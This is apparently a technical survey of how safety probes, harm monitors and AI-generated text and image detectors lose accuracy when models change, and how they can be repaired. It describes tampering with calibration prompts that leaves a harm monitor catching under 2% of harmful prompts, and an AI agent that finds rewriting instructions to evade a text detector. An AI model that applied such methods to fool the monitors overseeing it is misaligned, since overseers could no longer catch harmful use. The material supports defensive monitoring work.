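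An attacker can tamper with the stored prompts, so the owner needs to protect them. With a set of 1,000 prompts, a 1% target allows ten to score above the threshold. If an attacker slips in ten harmful prompts with high scores, those account for all ten, and the new threshold ends up above every benign prompt. In the nine cases, the monitor then caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

### Re-standardising the inputs

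Many probes standardise each number in the activation vector before using it, by subtracting that number's average over the training prompts and dividing by its standard deviation. Re-standardising recomputes these averages and standard deviations on the updated model without changing the probe's weights or threshold. It corrects each number separately, so it can undo uneven stretching that a new threshold can't, but not a rotation, which mixes the numbers together.

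The mix of prompts matters a great deal. Suppose one number averages 2 on benign prompts and 6 on harmful ones, and half the training prompts were harmful. The overall average is 4. With a standard deviation of 2, the two classes have standardised values of −1 and 1. An update then adds 1 to everything:

| Average subtracted | Benign | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Old average, 4 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| New average over a balanced set, 5 | −1 | 1 |
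| New average over benign prompts only, 3 | 0 | 2 |

The balanced set restores the original values, while the benign set leaves them further off than no repair would.

Shire and Kim found the same pattern. When they re-standardised the probe on its own balanced training prompts, the false-positive rate was 1.01 to 1.71 times its target. When they used traffic with 1% harmful prompts instead, the rate was 5 to 10 times the target on Aegis and more than 20 times on WildGuardMix, which was worse than no repair in eight of nine cases. Most live traffic is benign, so an owner should not use live traffic for this repair.

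Re-standardising on a balanced set was less exact than re-setting the threshold and needed more data. It is probably most useful where scores have shifted and the owner does not want to change the threshold. Correcting the averages alone may be enough, since it accounted for about three quarters of the improvement in pooled results. *Frozen Input-Harm Probes Under Compression*, an anonymous submission that Shire and Kim summarise, used this simpler correction on compressed models and recovered most of the lost detection on its main layers.

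### Realigning the activations

Realignment can also undo rotations. The owner runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a map that turns each new activation x′ into an estimate of the old one. The frozen probe then reads the estimate:

score = w·(Ax′ + c) + b,

where A is a matrix and c a vector. Multiplying this out gives another linear probe, with weights Aᵀw (A with its rows and columns swapped, times w) and bias w·c + b. Realignment thus amounts to finding new probe weights without labels. One map also serves every probe on the same layer, which is convenient for an owner with dozens of them.

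A is hard to fit because it is so large. With 4,096 numbers per activation, it has almost 17 million entries, while 1,000 prompts provide only about 4 million numbers to fit it to. Many different maps would match those prompts perfectly but fail on other prompts, so the fit needs a constraint. Ridge regression penalises large entries in A. The Procrustes method allows only rotations, reflections and a shift, so it cannot undo stretching.

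Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations of model, property, update and layer, of which 111 needed repair. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought the probe above 0.70. Realignment succeeded in all 111:

| Property | Cells that needed repair, of 54 |
|---|---|
| Privacy | 51 |
| Harmfulness | 27 |
| High stakes | 24 |
| Refusal | 9 |

The criterion is lenient, but typical results were well above it. Privacy probes, which had lost 0.13 to 0.15, recovered to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Harmfulness probes also recovered fully. As a control, Duan fitted maps to mismatched pairs of old and new activations, taken from different prompts. Those maps made the probes much worse, so the recovery depended on a real correspondence between the two models.

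Realignment doesn't always repair a probe well. In *Fighting the Drift*, which followed probes through several stages of post-training, realignment closed much of the performance gap between the old probe and a retrained one. But sometimes the realigned probe still did worse than the retrained one, and sometimes it did worse than the old probe did without repair.

### Why realignment can restore the ranking and miss the false-positive target

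Shire and Kim reached a less favourable conclusion because they also checked the false-positive rate at the old threshold. Duan did not specify how to fit the map, so Shire and Kim tried both methods on their two groups of public updates and their own fine-tuning runs. The table counts cases in which the realigned probe's false-positive rate was wrong by more than a factor of 1.5.

| Updates | Ridge map | Procrustes map |
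|---|---|---|
| First group | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Second group | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Fine-tuning runs | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

All of these realigned probes passed on AUROC, but the frozen probes had passed too, so they had not needed repair by that measure.

The two studies dealt with different faults. Duan's probes had come to rank inputs less accurately, which changing the threshold can't fix, so a privacy probe that has fallen from 0.855 to 0.715 needs new weights. Shire and Kim's probes still ranked inputs well, but their scores no longer matched the old thresholds. They needed new thresholds and gained little from a map.

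A map can restore the AUROC without restoring the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold, because AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores, not their scale. Suppose benign scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2.326. If the map shrinks all scores by 10%, the AUROC stays the same, but only prompts that would have scored above 2.58 now raise an alarm. The false-positive rate falls from 1% to 0.49%. Ridge regression tends to shrink its estimates in this way, although Shire and Kim's tests of that explanation gave mixed results.

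For the Procrustes map, the remaining error was almost entirely a shift and stretch of the benign scores. The two-moment model predicted the realigned false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in every Procrustes test, but in only 56% to 63% of the ridge tests on public updates.

An owner whose probe no longer ranks examples correctly can therefore realign it first and then reset the threshold on the realigned scores. Duan listed recalibrating the scores as the next repair after realignment, but no probe needed it by the AUROC-based test. Recalibration normally preserves the order of the scores, so AUROC can't show whether it is needed, and the scores may still have been poorly calibrated.

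Realignment is less vulnerable to tampered data than re-setting a monitor's threshold. When Shire and Kim made high-scoring harmful prompts up to 1% of the data used to fit the map, the false-positive rate changed by a factor of two or more in only 5 of 162 tests. The same kind of tampering had almost disabled the monitors whose thresholds they re-set.

### Refitting with labels

The most thorough repair is to train a new probe on the updated model's activations, which works unless the update has erased the property the probe is meant to detect. In Duan's tests, new probes recovered nearly all of the lost AUROC.

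Retraining a probe is wasted effort if its threshold is the only problem. When Shire and Kim retrained probes after updating the models, AUROC typically rose by just 0.002. A retrained probe also has its own scale of scores, so it needs a new threshold anyway.

Repairing a probe or carrying it to another model mainly requires labels. As with re-testing, the owner can reuse old labels if the probe detects a property of the prompt, but needs new ones if it detects a property of the model's response.

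### Anchored probes for models of a different shape

To make a probe work on models with different widths and numbers of layers, Bakker and Louizos describe each input by its similarity to a fixed set of reference examples, called anchors. For an input x and anchors a₁ to aₖ, the description is a list of k angles:

r(x) = [angle(h(x), h(a₁)), …, angle(h(x), h(aₖ))],

where h is the model's activation vector and

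angle(u, v) = arccos(u·v / (|u| |v|)).

The list has one entry per anchor regardless of the model's width, so a probe trained on such lists can run on any model that has processed the same anchors.

Suppose a model with two numbers per activation represents three anchors as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and an input as (0.87, 0.5). The angles are about 30°, 60° and 150°. A second model has three numbers per activation and represents the same anchors as (0, 2, 0), (0, 0, 2) and (0, −2, 0), and the input as (0, 1.73, 1). An ordinary probe with two weights can't read this model, but the angles are again 30°, 60° and 150°. An anchored probe with the rule

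score = 0.01 × (second angle + third angle − 2 × first angle)

gives 1.5 for both. In practice the angles in two models only roughly agree, and how far they agree determines how well the probe transfers.

The main version of the method joins the activations from all of a model's layers into one vector before computing the angles, so it doesn't require matching one model's layers to another's. For Llama-3.1-8B, this reduces 131,072 numbers to 300 or 600 angles.

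Bakker and Louizos tested anchored probes on three kinds of task:

- Trivia: which answer to a multiple-choice question is correct, judged just before the model answers.
- Safety: whether Llama Guard, a separate text classifier, would label the model's response unsafe.
- Maths: whether a solution will turn out to be correct, judged from its first 128 tokens.

They treated each model in a pool as the new one in turn. Each time, they used the probe that transferred best among the other models, so the choice used no labels from the new model. The table gives AUROC for some of the datasets.

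| Dataset | Ordinary probe, own model | Anchored probe, own model | Anchored probe, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (trivia, two options) | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| MMLU (trivia, two options) | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| BeaverTails (safety) | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Toxic-chat (safety) | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| MATH-500 (maths) | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

Anchoring itself reduced accuracy only slightly. To measure the loss from changing models, Bakker and Louizos calculated how much of a probe's advantage over guessing remained. On BeaverTails this is (0.864 − 0.5)/(0.949 − 0.5), or 81%, and on Toxic-chat it is 90%. On average the probes kept 85% of their advantage on safety, 88% on maths and 91% on trivia. They kept the most, 99%, on a fourth task, predicting which option the model would choose.

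Ordinary probes performed at chance when moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, even though the two models have the same width and depth. The transfer worked because of the shared anchors, not just because the dimensions matched.

### Where anchored probes fail

The results were less reliable for model families outside the pool:

| Task | Average within the pool | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-12B | GPT-OSS-20B |
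|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, correct answer | 0.896 | 0.902 | 0.936 | 0.944 |
| Safety, BeaverTails | 0.864 | 0.792 | 0.630 | 0.575 |
| Safety, Toxic-chat | 0.836 | 0.876 | 0.726 | 0.669 |
| Maths | 0.780 | In the pool | In the pool | 0.524 |

Trivia probes transferred well everywhere, but the safety probes performed poorly on Gemma-3 and GPT-OSS. The BeaverTails figures are very uncertain because these newer models gave unsafe responses to only 1% to 5% of the prompts, or about two to ten of the 200 in each test. Toxic-chat had more unsafe responses and still showed large losses.

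The maths probe from other models was near chance on GPT-OSS, although a probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached 0.787. GPT-OSS therefore contained the information, but the probe from other models did not detect it. GPT-OSS was the only mixture-of-experts model in the maths test, which may be why. None of the models had several residual streams, so it is unknown whether anchored probes would work on a model that does.

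Transfer also tended to fail on models that were bad at the task. Every probe transferred to Llama-3.2-3B was near chance on the two-option version of TruthfulQA, on which that model was the least accurate. On MMLU questions, a probe from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.948 on a 70-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.960 for the larger model's own probe. Transfer from the larger model to the smaller one was near chance. A developer might therefore build a probe on a smaller, cheaper model and use it on a large one, at least within one family.

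AUROC understates the losses at strict thresholds. At a 10% false-positive rate, the maths probes identified 49% of correct solutions on their own model and 39% on a new one. Most operators want a far lower false-positive rate, so they would have to use benign prompts from the new model to set a new threshold, then check detection on that model.

### Anchored probes after fine-tuning

Anchored probes can also reduce the damage from an ordinary weight update. Bakker and Louizos compared them with ordinary probes in their refusal fine-tuning tests, with the anchored probes using the same six layers. The table shows the range of average AUROC losses across four versions of the update.

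| Model | Ordinary probe | Anchored, six layers joined | Anchored, one layer at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.080 to 0.098 | 0.033 to 0.042 | 0.040 to 0.074 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.048 to 0.081 | 0.001 to 0.012 | 0.065 to 0.130 |

The version that joined six layers was much more stable, but the single-layer version did no better than an ordinary probe on the larger model. Much of the benefit may therefore come from combining layers rather than from the angles. The tests did not include an ordinary probe on all six layers together, which would have separated the two effects.

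In this comparison, the anchors kept their activations from the original model. Rerunning them through the updated model didn't reliably help. On the 3B model, after the larger updates, it raised the six-layer probe's loss from about 0.035 to about 0.06. The anchors do have to be rerun for a model of a different width, because an angle only makes sense between vectors with the same number of dimensions.

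### Model stitching

Model stitching learns a direct map between two models' activations. It is realignment between two different models instead of two versions of one. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted such maps between smaller and larger members of the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. They trained two maps together, one in each direction, to predict one model's activations from the other's on the same text, with an added penalty when the maps failed to undo each other.

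Researchers tested the linear maps by running the first layers of one model, mapping the output into a second model, and running the second model's remaining layers. Mapping from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium gave a prediction error 11% higher than the medium model's own. Mapping from Gemma 2 2B to 9B gave an error 39% higher than the 9B model's own. In both cases the combined model predicted text no better than the smaller model alone, so a linear map can't make up for computation the smaller model didn't do.

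A probe needs less information than next-word prediction does, and probes transferred well between models. Chen and colleagues trained probes on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, then applied them to activations from the 160-million-parameter model that had been mapped into the smaller model's space. Averaged over eight classification tasks, the transferred probes were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model. As with realignment, the map and the probe combine into a single linear probe, so running it takes no extra computation.

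Sparse autoencoders still needed training, but starting from a transferred dictionary instead of a random one cut the computation required to reach high accuracy on the larger Pythia model by 30% to 50%, including the computation used for the map. Steering vectors for changing the language of a response transferred well for some languages and badly for others.

Neither stitching nor anchoring needs labels from the new model. Stitching can transfer an existing ordinary linear probe, but it needs a separate map for every pair of models, and the published tests cover only pairs from the same family. Anchoring needs one pass over a few hundred examples and has worked between families, but the owner must have built the probe for anchoring from the start.

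### What a stale probe costs

The table lists what each method needs, using the data sizes from the studies above.

| Method | Inputs to run on the new model | Labels | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold | 1,000 benign prompts | None new | None |
| Re-standardising | 3,200 training prompts, half harmful | Old ones, to keep the balance | None |
| Realignment | 1,000 prompts | None | Old model's activations on the same prompts |
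| New probe and threshold | 4,000 labelled and 1,000 benign prompts | Old ones if still valid, otherwise new | None |
| Anchored probe | 300 or 600 anchors | None for the new model | A probe built on anchors in advance |
| Stitching | Unlabelled text | None | Old model's activations on the same text |

The methods in most rows need little computation. A model with 7 billion parameters performs about 14 billion operations per token, so 1,000 prompts of 512 tokens take about 7 × 10¹⁵ operations, or less than a minute on one current data-centre processor. A full refit uses five times as many prompts. Shire and Kim's method also compares eight regularisation strengths at 15 to 22 layers, depending on the model, with five random seeds. These 600 to 880 small fits use saved activations, so the language model doesn't have to run again.

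Retraining a probe that detects a property of the prompt therefore takes hardly more effort than realigning it, and is more dependable. Duan recommends trying realignment first and retraining only if that fails. That order makes most sense when the old labels are missing or no longer valid, or when one map can repair many probes at once. An owner who keeps the labelled prompts can train a new probe after almost any change, including one that makes the old probe impossible to run.

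Labeling the model's own responses takes longer. At half a minute per response, a person would need about 33 hours to label 4,000 of them. A text classifier can label them instead, as Llama Guard did for Bakker and Louizos, but the new probe then learns the classifier's mistakes.

A delay in noticing the fault can be a far bigger problem than the repair. After the Mistral chat update, the monitor's detection rate for harmful prompts fell from 74% to 37%. If users sent 100 harmful prompts a day, the monitor would miss about 37 more of them each day, or roughly 1,100 more in a month. Its ranking had barely changed, so a new threshold would probably have caught most of them.

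## How classifiers of text and images age as generators change

A classifier that takes only finished text or images as input can still run after any component of the model that produced them changes, because it doesn't depend on that model's internal design. But it can become less accurate when a new model writes or draws differently, or when people start to write or draw differently.

How much a change of generator affects a classifier depends on what the classifier detects. A safety classifier detects harmful prompts and answers, and instructions for making a nerve agent are harmful whichever model wrote them. A detector of AI-generated text or images relies on traces left by the generator, and a new generator may not leave the same traces.

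### Safety classifiers

A classifier that reads only prompts gives the same prompt the same score before and after an update to the model it guards. An update is more likely to affect a classifier that reads answers, because the new model may phrase the same harmful instructions differently. The size of this effect is unclear, because no published study appears to have run one frozen safety classifier on the answers of successive versions of a model. The evidence comes instead from other changes in the input.

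Some of these changes sharply lower a classifier's score. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) describes an entry in a contest that included a safety classification task. A classifier based on the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa scored 0.834 on validation data that resembled its training data, but 0.448 on the contest's test data, which differed from the training data. The team got a better result, an F1 score of 0.66, by checking only whether the user's query was harmful and whether the model had refused it. (F1 combines the share of harmful cases caught with the share of flags that are correct.) The team recognised refusals with more than 100 text patterns in 22 languages. These patterns would probably need regular additions, since a new model may refuse in words that match none of them.

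A safety classifier can also go out of date because what people say changes, even if the model it guards stays the same. *Hatevolution* (2025) tested 20 language models on hate speech, where vocabulary shifts quickly, and found that fixed and time-sensitive benchmarks gave conflicting results about the models' performance.

Operators can watch for such shifts without new labels. The monitor in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) compares a classifier's recent scores with its earlier ones, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, and raises an alarm when the gap is unusually large. After an alarm, a second component lets the classifier abstain on uncertain cases. In the paper's tests, abstaining often failed to restore the intended reliability, so an alarm is a better reason to re-test the classifier than to start an automatic repair.

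### Text detectors across 23 model versions

Mistakes by text detectors can have serious consequences for writers. In 2026 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, screened one of its tracks with a commercial detector and rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, without review.

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, tested how well detectors of AI-assisted writing work on new models. They took 4,000 abstracts published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* between 2009 and 2018, before ChatGPT existed. They had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite each abstract. For every model, they trained a detector on rewrites by the same company's earlier models and set its threshold to flag 1% of human-written abstracts.

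The detector caught at least 85% of the rewrites for 18 of the 20 models that had predecessors to train on, but few for the other two. The table shows those two and three of the 18.

| New model | Date | Change in design | Rewrites caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | Mixture of experts | 99.2% |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | New Qwen architecture | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Not public | 26.6% |
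| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | Not public | 85.5% |
| Muse-Glimmer | August 2026 | First open model of Meta's Muse family | 3.8% |

Both failures were abrupt. Detection fell from 99% for Llama 4 Maverick to 4% for Muse-Glimmer, the next Meta model in the study. Detectors trained on the new models' own rewrites caught 100% for GPT-5 and 97% for Muse-Glimmer, so the rewrites were still detectable. Part of the GPT-5 failure came from the threshold, since allowing 5% false alarms instead of 1% raised detection from 27% to 58%. The same change raised detection for Muse-Glimmer only to 14%, not far above the 5% that random flagging would catch.

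A detector trained only on GPT-4 and never updated caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any OpenAI model from GPT-5 onwards. One trained only on Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of the rewrites by Qwen3.8, released almost two years later. Detectors trained on the three GPT-5.6 models also failed on older text, catching at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. A detector for one generation can therefore miss text from an older or newer one because the two write differently, not simply because newer models are harder to detect.

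Nakajima and Mizuno traced much of the pattern to vocabulary. For each pair of models, they compared how often each word appeared in the rewrites, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), with M = ½(P + Q).

P and Q are the two models' word frequencies, M is their average, and D(P‖M) is the sum of p × log₂(p/m) over all words. The JSD is 0 for identical frequencies and 1 for vocabularies with no words in common. Suppose one model uses only "shows" and "reveals", equally often, and another uses them 90% and 10% of the time. M is then 70% and 30%, the two D terms are 0.126 and 0.168, and the JSD is their average, 0.147.

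Detection transferred worse between models with a larger divergence, with a rank correlation of −0.85. Adjusting for the time between releases changed the correlation only to −0.79. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer had the largest divergences from their nearest predecessors. An operator can calculate the divergence from a sample of a new model's text on the day of its release, without knowing its architecture.

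Retraining on every model helps, but it involves a tradeoff between catching rewrites and wrongly flagging human text. Running all 23 single-model detectors side by side caught at least 98.6% of each model's rewrites but flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on a mix of all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed 34% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

### Other text detectors

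Pangram, a widely used commercial detector, has different weaknesses. In Nakajima and Mizuno's tests, version 3.3.2 flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts as AI-generated. It missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites but 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. Pangram released this version nine months after GPT-5 and three months before Muse-Glimmer, which may explain the difference. But across all 23 models, its miss rate was not significantly related to the models' release dates.

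*Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) documents a similar failure as it happened. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, Pangram flagged only 34% of the abstracts the model wrote, after near-perfect results on older models. Pangram's own test at the time found 99.5% detection for GPT-5.4, and Ren and colleagues could not establish why the results differed. The study's texts and prompt may have been unlike those Pangram trained on. Detection improved substantially with the May update.

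Some detectors need no examples of AI text. Fast-DetectGPT uses a separate language model, the scoring model, to calculate how probable a text is, then compares this with the probability it would expect:

score = (log-probability of the text − expected log-probability) / standard deviation.

The detector tends to score AI-generated text higher than human text. *EvoBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested it and RADAR, a trained classifier, on successive versions of several models. The table gives AUROC averaged over five kinds of text.

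| Change of generator | Fast-DetectGPT | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku, March to October 2024 | 0.91 to 0.65 | 0.84 to 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet, February to October 2024 | 0.85 to 0.76 | 0.80 to 0.73 |
| GPT-4o, May to November 2024 | 0.80 to 0.73 | 0.79 to 0.75 |
| Qwen 7B, version 1.5 to 2.5 | 0.80 to 0.83 | 0.71 to 0.73 |
| Llama 2 7B chat to a pruned 1.3B version | 0.95 to 0.61 | 0.74 to 0.79 |

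The Claude Haiku update and the pruning of Llama 2 greatly reduced one detector's performance but barely affected or even improved the other's. The effect also depended on the kind of text. After the Haiku update, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.84 on news articles and from 0.94 to 0.46 on academic writing.

Fast-DetectGPT works best when its scoring model resembles the generator. When Yu and colleagues used a pruned Llama model for scoring, the average AUROC on pruned generators rose from 0.68 to 0.89. *WaveDetect* (2026) reports that the performance of its detector, which also uses a scoring model, varied little across versions of GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, although closely related versions are an easier test than a new generation of models.

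Large general-purpose models can also act as detectors. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol identified the authorship of 200 stories written after their training cutoffs about as accurately as they did for older stories. But the AI-written stories came from these same two models, so the test did not cover new generators.

### From adversarial networks to diffusion

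The architecture of image generators changed more fundamentally. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network generates an image in a single pass and a second classifies images as real or generated. The two are trained against each other. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps. GANs produced most of the realistic AI images until about 2021, and diffusion models such as DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion overtook them in 2022.

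Detectors built for GANs did badly on images from diffusion models. In *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes* (2022), a detector trained on several GANs caught 26% of diffusion images at a 1% false-positive rate. *DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2023) found that existing detectors were less than 60% accurate, when guessing would give 50%.

But detectors could do just as badly when the new generator was another GAN. *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025) tested detectors trained on a single GAN, ProGAN. One of them, CNNDetection, caught 95.9% of ProGAN's images but only 0.2% to 29% of those in five sets from other GANs, while wrongly flagging about 1% of real images. A detector built on CLIP, a model pretrained on a huge set of captioned images, caught 48% to 98% of the same five sets. CNNDetection's rates on the other GANs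 were about as low as the 26% from the switch to diffusion, or lower, probably in part because it had been trained on only one generator. The variety of a detector's training data can therefore matter as much as whether the new generator has the same architecture.

Detectors also transferred better from diffusion models to GANs than from GANs to diffusion models. In the 2022 study of deepfakes, a detector trained on several diffusion models caught 94% of GAN images. The study's explanation is that GANs leave conspicuous traces of their own, which a detector trained on GANs learns to rely on, while one trained on diffusion models has to learn subtler traces that both kinds of generator share. Not every diffusion detector transfers this well. *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) tested five detectors for diffusion images on StyleGAN, and two reached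 about 95% accuracy while the other three were close to 50%.

*On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models* (2022) helps to distinguish a detector with a bad threshold from one whose scores no longer reliably rank generated images above real ones. A detector trained on Latent Diffusion had an accuracy of 62.5% but an AUROC of 0.96 on images from GLIDE, another diffusion model. On DALL-E 2, also a diffusion model, its AUROC was 0.74, lower than on any of the GANs tested. The researchers then combined this detector with one trained on ProGAN and recalibrated the scores, using two real and two generated images per generator. Accuracy rose from 52.5% to 89.2% on GLIDE, but only from 50% to 66.9% on DALL-E 2.

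Later detectors recovered most of the lost accuracy. DIRE rebuilds each image with a diffusion model and measures the error, which tends to be smaller for diffusion-generated images than for real ones. It averaged 99.9% accuracy across several diffusion models. *GenShield* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 94.9% on a 2023 benchmark of GANs and diffusion models, which does not include the latest generators.

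### Testing in order of release

Randomly splitting old and new examples between training and test sets hides ageing, because the detector trains on the same generators it is tested on. Researchers who study malware, which changes constantly to avoid detection, worked out how to prevent this. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) examined Android malware classifiers with published F1 scores of up to 0.99. Using 129,000 apps spanning more than three years, it showed that unrealistic tests had inflated such scores.

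Their remedy is to make all training examples older than all test examples and to keep the share of malware in the test set realistic. Harmful and harmless examples should also come from the same periods. Otherwise a classifier can score well by recognising the date, for instance when all the human texts are from 2015 and all the AI texts from 2026.

The method's summary measure, area under time (AUT), averages performance over successive test periods. With scores f₁ to f_N, it averages each pair of neighbouring scores and then takes the mean of the results:

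AUT = [(f₁ + f₂)/2 + (f₂ + f₃)/2 + … + (f_{N−1} + f_N)/2] / (N − 1).

Here are two invented detectors, each tested for four quarters after training:

| Detector | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | AUT | Largest fall between quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

For A, the sum is (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.70)/3, and for B it is (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.65)/3. Both give 0.80, although A declines steadily and B drops in a single step. An operator who wants to know when to re-test needs the individual scores as well as the AUT. Long test periods can also hide a sudden drop. If a detector's hit rate falls from 95% to 35% halfway through a quarter, the quarterly figure is 65%. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the work, therefore lets researchers choose the length of the periods, and it warns that even regularly retrained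 classifiers may not perform consistently.

Epstein, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Online Detection of AI-Generated Images*, applied release-order testing to 14 image generators from 2020 to 2023. They added one generator at a time to the training data and tested the detector on later ones. The detector's AUROC was at least 0.98 on many generators it had not yet trained on, including both versions of Stable Diffusion. Its accuracy was less dependable. It scored every GLIDE image above every real one but labelled only 15% of the GLIDE images as generated.

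*AI-GenBench* (Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2025) extended this to 36 generators from 2017 to 2024, in nine groups of four. Performance on the next group fell noticeably twice. The smaller fall came with a group of early diffusion models that included GLIDE and Latent Diffusion. The larger came two groups later, with DeepFloyd IF and three versions of Stable Diffusion. By then the training data included Latent Diffusion, whose design Stable Diffusion shares, so a new architecture can't be the main reason for the larger fall. Epstein and colleagues found no such fall for Stable Diffusion, perhaps because their training data contained no GANs or because they altered the test images less.

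More recent detectors still lose some performance on new generators. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) tested five detectors, all given the same training, on images from 33 generators, 14 of them released after December 2024. The best detector had an average AUROC of 0.961 overall and 0.934 on those 14, which implies about 0.98 on the 19 older generators. Another fell from about 0.96 on the older generators to 0.86 on the newer ones, while the weakest stayed near 0.82 on both.

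### Slope or step

When a detector is tested on one developer's successive models, its performance drops mostly at a few releases, but across everything people post online, the decline looks more gradual. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) tested six frozen detectors, three specialised and three general-purpose models, on 10,866 AI-generated images that users of the social network X had flagged as misleading between 2023 and 2025, along with an equal number of real ones. When the results were grouped by half-year, the share of AI images caught fell for all six detectors. It fell from 75% to 39% for RINE, a specialised detector, and from 82% to 62% for Google's Gemma 3. False alarms stayed roughly stable.

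A series of steps could produce this slope if new generators replaced old ones gradually. Suppose a detector catches 75% of images from an old generator and 35% from a new one. As the new generator's share of posts rises from 0% to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the hit rate falls from 75% to 65%, 55%, 45% and 35%. Chrysidis and colleagues did not record which generator made each image, so their data can't confirm this explanation.

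Human writing, by contrast, seems to drift gradually. Ren and colleagues trained a detector on sentences from 2010 abstracts and tested it on later ones, all from before modern language models. It recognised 85.9% of sentences from 2010 as human, but only 73.4% of those from 2020. This drift causes more false alarms, and it is hard to correct because verified human writing from recent years is scarce.

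A generator's age alone does not explain a detector's errors well. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) found that detectors flagged 45% of texts that Llama 2 had very lightly polished, but only 25% to 32% for several newer models. *LLMTrace* (2025) found the opposite trend for one detector, whose F1 score rose by 0.109 for each year later that a generator was released. This is probably because that detector's training data contained few texts from small, old models and many from models like the newer ones.

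A change in architecture affects detection mainly when it changes the traces left in the output, as the switch from GANs to diffusion did. Detectors worked almost as well after the moves to Qwen3 and to a mixture of experts in Llama 4, which suggests that developers can redesign a text generator without changing its writing enough to defeat a detector. It is not publicly known whether architecture contributed to the GPT-5 failure. The choice of training data, for the generator as well as the detector, seems a more likely cause of most step changes in detection.

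Deliberate evasion can cause a sudden drop in detection even without a new model. Ren and colleagues had an AI agent search for rewriting instructions that would get text past the detector Pangram. With the same generator, detection fell from 96% to 27%. The team also retrained its own detector on the evasive text, but this helped only until the agent found new instructions. After three rounds, the retrained detector caught 49% of AI sentences.

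Retraining on the incoming texts, without labels, worked better. The method trains a classifier to accept all the known human writing while flagging as much of the new batch as possible. Texts from the same generator or rewriting tool tend to resemble one another, so they stand out as a group even when each would pass alone. This detector caught 99% of AI sentences in the final round. It needs a large enough batch, and the known human writing must still resemble current human writing.

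## Whether model fingerprints survive modification

People use model fingerprints for two purposes that require opposite properties. The first is tracing a model's descendants. The owner of an open model may want to know whether someone has fine-tuned it and released the result as their own. *SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) mentions a case in which a fingerprint exposed a student group that had plagiarized a model called MiniCPM. For this purpose, a fingerprint should stay the same when the model changes.

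The second purpose is to detect when a provider has swapped the model behind an interface. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of a provider that charges for Llama-3.1-405B but saves money by serving the 70B version or a heavily quantised one. For this purpose, the test should react to changes in the model. A customer who monitors the model's answers has another reason to want such a test, because an unannounced swap could leave the monitor out of date.

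### Comparing weights

The simplest fingerprint is a vector of all a model's weights, which can be compared with another model's vector by cosine similarity. *HuRef* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues), which introduced one of the first fingerprinting methods for large language models, found that descendants of LLaMA-7B stayed very similar to it by this measure, while independently trained models had a similarity of almost zero.

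Cosine similarity can understate how closely two models match, because different weights can describe the same model. Suppose attention multiplies a query weight of 2 by a key weight of 3. Doubling the first and halving the second gives 4 and 1.5. The product is still 6, so the model behaves the same, but the cosine similarity between (2, 3) and (4, 1.5) is only 0.81. Reordering the neurons in a feed-forward network also changes the weights without changing the output.

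HuRef therefore compares products in which such changes cancel out:

X·W_Q·W_Kᵀ·Xᵀ, X·W_V·W_O·Xᵀ and X·W₁·W₂·Xᵀ.

X holds the embeddings of a fixed set of tokens. The first product uses the query and key matrices of attention, the second uses its value and output matrices, and the third uses the two feed-forward matrices. Each product is a table with one row and one column per token, whatever the model's width. The HuRef score is the cosine similarity between two models' tables. It is designed to stay nearly the same when neurons are reordered, when the attention matrices are changed in ways that cancel out, and when ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes to the weights.

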